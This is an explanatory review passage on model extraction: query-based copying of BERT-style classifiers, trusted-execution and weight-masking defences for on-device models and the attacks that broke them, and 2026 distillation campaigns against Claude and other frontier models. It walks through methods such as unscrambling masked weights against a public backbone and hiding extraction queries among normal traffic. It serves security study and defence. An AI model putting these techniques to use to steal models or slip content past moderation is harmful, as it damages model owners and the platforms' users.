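An efficient attack may also finish before any defence responds, as Zhao and colleagues warn in their survey of attacks on language models. The smallest SST-2 attack by Dai and colleagues used 201 queries, or 13% of one window. If the owner checks each window only when it is full, the attacker may already have every answer when the alarm is raised. The 769 real inputs that were enough to copy a frozen BERT sentiment classifier would look like normal use. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark for text generators, two detectors, including the one based on MMD,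 recognized an attack that wrote its own queries from templates, but could barely tell honest traffic from an attack that used ordinary questions.

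## What does the finding mean for products built on public models today?

Krishna and colleagues attacked services that returned either one of a few fixed answers or a short span of the input. The attacker had a suitable public pretrained model, could send tens of thousands of queries, and had no easier way to get a good classifier. Few products in 2026 fully match that description. Narrow classifiers behind an API come closest, but companies also ship fine-tuned models to customers' devices, and rival labs train on the output of large chat models.

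### A public backbone with a secret part

Running a model on a customer's phone or computer makes it respond faster and keeps the customer's text private, but it also gives the customer access to the weights. To hide them, a company can use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose memory the device's owner can't read even with full control of the operating system. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that running a whole network inside a TEE can take 50 times as long. Designers therefore keep a small part of the model in the TEE and run the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), where the customer can see everything.

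Cloud services can use the same split. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes an earlier system, LoRATEE, that keeps private LoRA adapters in a trusted execution environment and sends the linear layers of the base model to an untrusted GPU.

In the older designs, the owner fine-tunes the whole public network and then decides which weights to hide. Zhang and colleagues attacked five of these designs. They copied the exposed weights into the public model and left its other weights unchanged. They then trained this copy on the victim's hard labels for a set of pictures less than 1% the size of the victim's training set, which is fewer than 500 queries for the two tasks below. The victim is a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and the scores are the copy's accuracy on real test pictures.

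| What the TEE hides | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9 | 81.6 |
| The last layer | 87.6 | 70.1 |
| The first four layers | 93.9 | 78.0 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 89.9 | 74.8 |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.6 | 79.3 |
| Non-linear layers, with the other weights scrambled | 91.6 | 78.5 |
| Private slices added to a public backbone (TEESlice) | 31.4 | 10.9 |
| The whole model | 19.9 | 15.4 |

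Hiding only the last layer does little to prevent copying, because the rest of the fine-tuned model is exposed and a few hundred labels are enough to train a new last layer. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so any large part the owner exposes contains some of what the model learned from private data.

TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues designed, reverses the order. The owner leaves the public backbone unchanged and trains small private "slices" that connect its layers. The slices stay in the TEE, and the GPU holds only weights that anyone can download. The accuracy loss was small, about 0.3% in relative terms for the larger networks, whereas freezing BERT under a single linear head reduced accuracy much more. Unlike a head, a slice can change the signal in the middle of the network.

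The TEE must also hide the numbers that pass between the slices and the backbone from the GPU, since they would reveal what the slices compute. It adds a random mask to each number before sending it to the GPU. Suppose the number is 5, the mask is 9 and the backbone multiplies by 3. The GPU receives 14 and returns 42. The TEE subtracts 3 × 9 = 27, which it computed beforehand, and gets 15, the correct result for 5.

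### How strong is the comparison with full shielding?

Zhang and colleagues consider a design secure if copying it is no easier than copying a model that sits entirely in the TEE and returns only labels. That standard is sensible, but their attack on the fully shielded model looks weak. They also tested BART, a pretrained language model from 2019, on SST-2, where the copies scored 50.92% against both TEESlice and full shielding. This is exactly the share of positive reviews in SST-2's development set, so the copies probably labeled every review positive. The attack had at most 673 labels, but Dai and colleagues' BERT copies agreed with their victim on 86.5% of reviews after 536 well-chosen Wikipedia sentences. A better attack would probably have learned much more from the same number of labels.

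The 1% limit is also only an assumption about the attacker. In the ResNet18 results above, the TEESlice prototype handled about 64 CIFAR-10 pictures a second, fast enough to label all 50,000 training pictures in 13 minutes. Nobody charges for queries on a device the attacker owns, and the company may never see them unless the TEE counts or limits them. Zhang and colleagues tested budgets of up to 30,000 queries and found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. This suggests that exposing the backbone gives an attacker little extra help, but a copy trained on 30,000 answers might still be good with either defense.

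Returning only labels is unlikely to protect a product much either, because the BERT attack worked almost as well with labels alone. All 24 popular phone apps that Zhang and colleagues surveyed returned only labels.

### Scrambled weights and the public original

Other designs leave the fine-tuned weights on the GPU in scrambled form. The TEE might shuffle the columns of each weight matrix and multiply each column by a secret number, then undo both changes in the result. An attacker with the public model can easily reverse the scrambling, because fine-tuning usually changes each column only slightly.

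A small made-up matrix shows how. The public columns are (4, 1) and (1, 3), and fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, 0.9) and (0.8, 3.1). The TEE multiplies them by 3 and 2 and swaps them, so the attacker sees (1.6, 6.2) and (12.3, 2.7). Scaling doesn't change a column's direction. The cosine of (12.3, 2.7) is over 0.999 with the public (4, 1) and 0.51 with (1, 3), so the attacker can match it to the first public column. Shrinking it to that column's length gives (4.03, 0.88), close to the secret (4.1, 0.9). A little fine-tuning on the victim's answers can correct the remaining error.

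Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked designs of this kind in *Game of Arrows* and proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, that also shifts the columns' directions. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke ArrowCloak. In *LoRO*, Xiong (2025) reported a mask that took 1.49 times the normal running time and under which copying was no more successful than under full shielding.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) broke both in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. Some designs change their masks regularly, which gives the attacker several scrambled versions of the same weights. Their attack, Collapse, compares these versions to remove the masks, matches the columns to the public model, and fine-tunes on up to 1% of the task data (about 3,900 labelled examples for MNLI and 670 for SST-2). In the table, "old masks" combines all the earlier techniques,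 and "new masks" is a defence that Zhou and colleagues propose, which mixes columns and rows together. Qwen2.5 is a family of open general-purpose language models.

| Victim | Task | Public model and labels only | Old masks | New masks | Weights in the open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | MNLI | 45.8 | 83.7 | 35.9 | 84.7 |
| BERT-base | SST-2 | 58.2 | 93.4 | 60.0 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MNLI | 66.4 | 83.4 | 67.0 | 84.4 |
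| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 51.2 | 92.4 | 66.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MNLI | 72.4 | 89.3 | 74.7 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SST-2 | 69.5 | 94.9 | 64.0 | 96.7 |

With the old masks, an attacker's copies are almost as good as if the owner had published the weights. With the new masks, the copies' average accuracy falls to that of copies made without using the exposed weights. But Zhou and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to the new masks, and they say they don't claim universal security. ArrowCloak and LoRO each lasted about a year, so it would be unwise to rely on a successor tested only against an attack designed for different masks.

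The labels-only scores for SST-2 again look too low, and they come from single runs. On MNLI, the labels-only score rises from 45.8% with BERT-base to 72.4% with the larger Qwen model, using the same share of the data. The victim model changes along with the attacker's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better attacker model, but it suggests that labels alone become more useful to an attacker as public models improve.

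### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption and secure hardware can keep people from reading a model's weights, but customers can still read its answers, because those are the product. Papers on these systems often limit their claims accordingly. *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for running language models across a trusted execution environment and a GPU, excludes attacks that use prompts and responses. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts parts of a model and its adapters, and considers attackers who try to restore the missing weights through mathematical methods or limited fine-tuning.

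*VeilTune* (2026) treats copying a model through its answers as a real threat. In its setting, one company has a private LoRA adapter for a public model such as RoBERTa, another has private labelled text, and they train the adapter together without revealing either to each other. The data owner can follow the protocol and still add public sentences to the training batches as extra queries, then use the results to build a copy of the adapter. This is close to the WIKI attack and doesn't require breaking the system's cryptography.

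An attacker on a split product therefore knows for certain which backbone the victim uses, whereas Krishna and colleagues only assumed that their attacker knew. This knowledge helps most when the owner changed little. If the owner added only a linear head, an attacker can recover it by solving equations, and copies of image classifiers adapted with LoRA were much better when they started from the victim's own backbone. Zhang and colleagues gave their attackers data from the task itself, as did Zhou and colleagues, so their results don't show that random words would work as queries against a split model.

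### Classifiers that an open model could replace

Companies also still sell narrow classifiers as services. A moderation service flags abusive posts, for example, and a medical-coding service reads a doctor's notes and assigns the standard billing codes. These services resemble the 2019 victim models because they take in text and return an answer from a fixed list, and their owners may well have started from a public model.

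The attacker's alternatives to extraction have changed since 2019, though. Back then, someone with a public BERT and no labelled data had an untrained classification head, which is no better than guessing. Today they can download a general language model and instruct it in a sentence to do the task, as Dai and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to detect hate speech. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the model gets instructions but no labelled examples of the task.

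Krishna and colleagues had no zero-shot baseline. For an attacker who wants accuracy, the value of a copy is now

value = (accuracy of the copy) − (accuracy of the best model available without the victim).

The best MNLI copy made from nonsense queries scored 79.7%. If an open model scored 85% from instructions alone, the attacker would have paid for a worse classifier. If the open model scored 70%, the copy would be almost 10 points more accurate. On BoolQ, an open model would need only 67% to beat the copy made with the 1x query budget, and on SST-2 it would need about 92%.

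Nobody needs to extract an MNLI classifier, because models already trained on MNLI are free to download. Dai and colleagues used one to filter their queries. The four datasets stood in for private tasks, but they are public, and their test questions, or discussions of them, may have been in a model's pretraining data. Zero-shot scores on them would therefore also be a weaker guide to performance on a company's own task than they seem.

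Later work on extraction doesn't always fill the gap. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models on small amounts of task data but didn't report how well the models followed a plain instruction. An attack that reaches 51.2% on film reviews is of little use to someone whose language model can already tell positive reviews from negative ones.

A copy is still valuable when the victim model was trained on information that open models lack. A general model can be given a published moderation policy, but it hasn't been trained on the thousands of borderline decisions that shaped how the service applies that policy. In medical coding, the list of codes may be public, while the notes that show how experienced coders apply them are private. Random queries also work worst on these tasks. Random Wikipedia sentences failed against the hate-speech detector because so few of them received the rarer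 label, and random general English would probably fail to produce most of the codes in a medical system too.

An attacker could label the easy texts with an open model and pay to query the victim's service only for the difficult ones. Wanting a small, cheap classifier is no longer a good reason to attack a service, because the open model can label the classifier's training texts. This option also weakens the earlier cost comparison, which assumed that the alternative to querying the service was paying people to label texts.

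As zero-shot models improve, attackers have less reason to copy a classifier for its accuracy, but no less reason to copy it to match its predictions. Someone who wants to slip an abusive post past a moderation service still needs a copy of the service's classifier, because even an accurate open model makes different mistakes.

### The campaigns against frontier models

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese AI companies of extraction on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The largest 1x attack on BERT used 392,702 queries, about a fortieth as many.

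Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and in some cases on what other companies had observed. Outsiders can't check these records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it used the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The three companies had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

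In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supported the general accusation in a joint advisory. It names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three. It reports that they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The dates may be approximate, or the list may include models used to train later versions.

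People use "distillation" and "extraction" for both these campaigns and the BERT attack. Zhao and colleagues cover both with one definition, but the two problems have little in common beyond training one model on another's answers.

| | BERT attack, 2019 | Campaigns reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's answer | A class, or a span of the passage | Long generated text, including reasoning and code |
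| What the attacker wants | One narrow task | Broad skills such as coding and using tools |
| Queries | Random words or altered Wikipedia text | Purposeful prompts, often variations on a theme |
| Attacker's starting point | The victim's public backbone, or another public one | The attacker's own model |
| Measured result | Accuracy and agreement on test data | None in Anthropic's account |

An attacker can learn far more from a long answer than from a label. A hard label for MNLI carries at most 1.58 bits, while a 500-token answer would carry over 300 times as much if each token carried just one bit. Much of that would be wording the attacker can't use, but a worked solution also shows the steps that led to the result. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce training data for reasoning.

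According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses against set criteria for use in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from their scores. Because the student learns from grades here instead of imitating answers, it could in principle find answers that the victim would never have written.

Meaningless prompts would be a poor way to get any of this from a chat model. A classifier has to assign a class to every string, even nonsense, and with BERT those forced choices revealed the rule it had learned. A chat model can reply that it doesn't understand. The prompts Anthropic describes look ordinary individually. One example asks for the work of an expert data analyst, and it stands out only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

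Claude's weights have never been public, so an attacker can't start from the same pretrained model. The student models trained on Claude's answers already had extensive pretraining of their own, and good features from that pretraining probably help them learn from those answers, much as XLNet's features helped it learn from BERT's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extraction is becoming easier as companies standardize on transformers, and cite the BERT attack in support. But that attack shows the value of public pretrained weights, and companies can all use transformers without making their weights public.

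The victim model also keeps changing, so a rival lab has reason to return for every new release, whereas an attacker copying a BERT classifier can stop once the copy is good enough. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

It is also harder to say what counts as theft. Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute over distilling Anthropic's models raises the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breaches of its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

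The agencies recommend defences familiar from smaller models: watching for unusual accounts, sharing evidence between companies, and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. As with smaller models, altering answers depends on suspecting the right people, which can be hard. Anthropic's totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account, and one network reselling access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.
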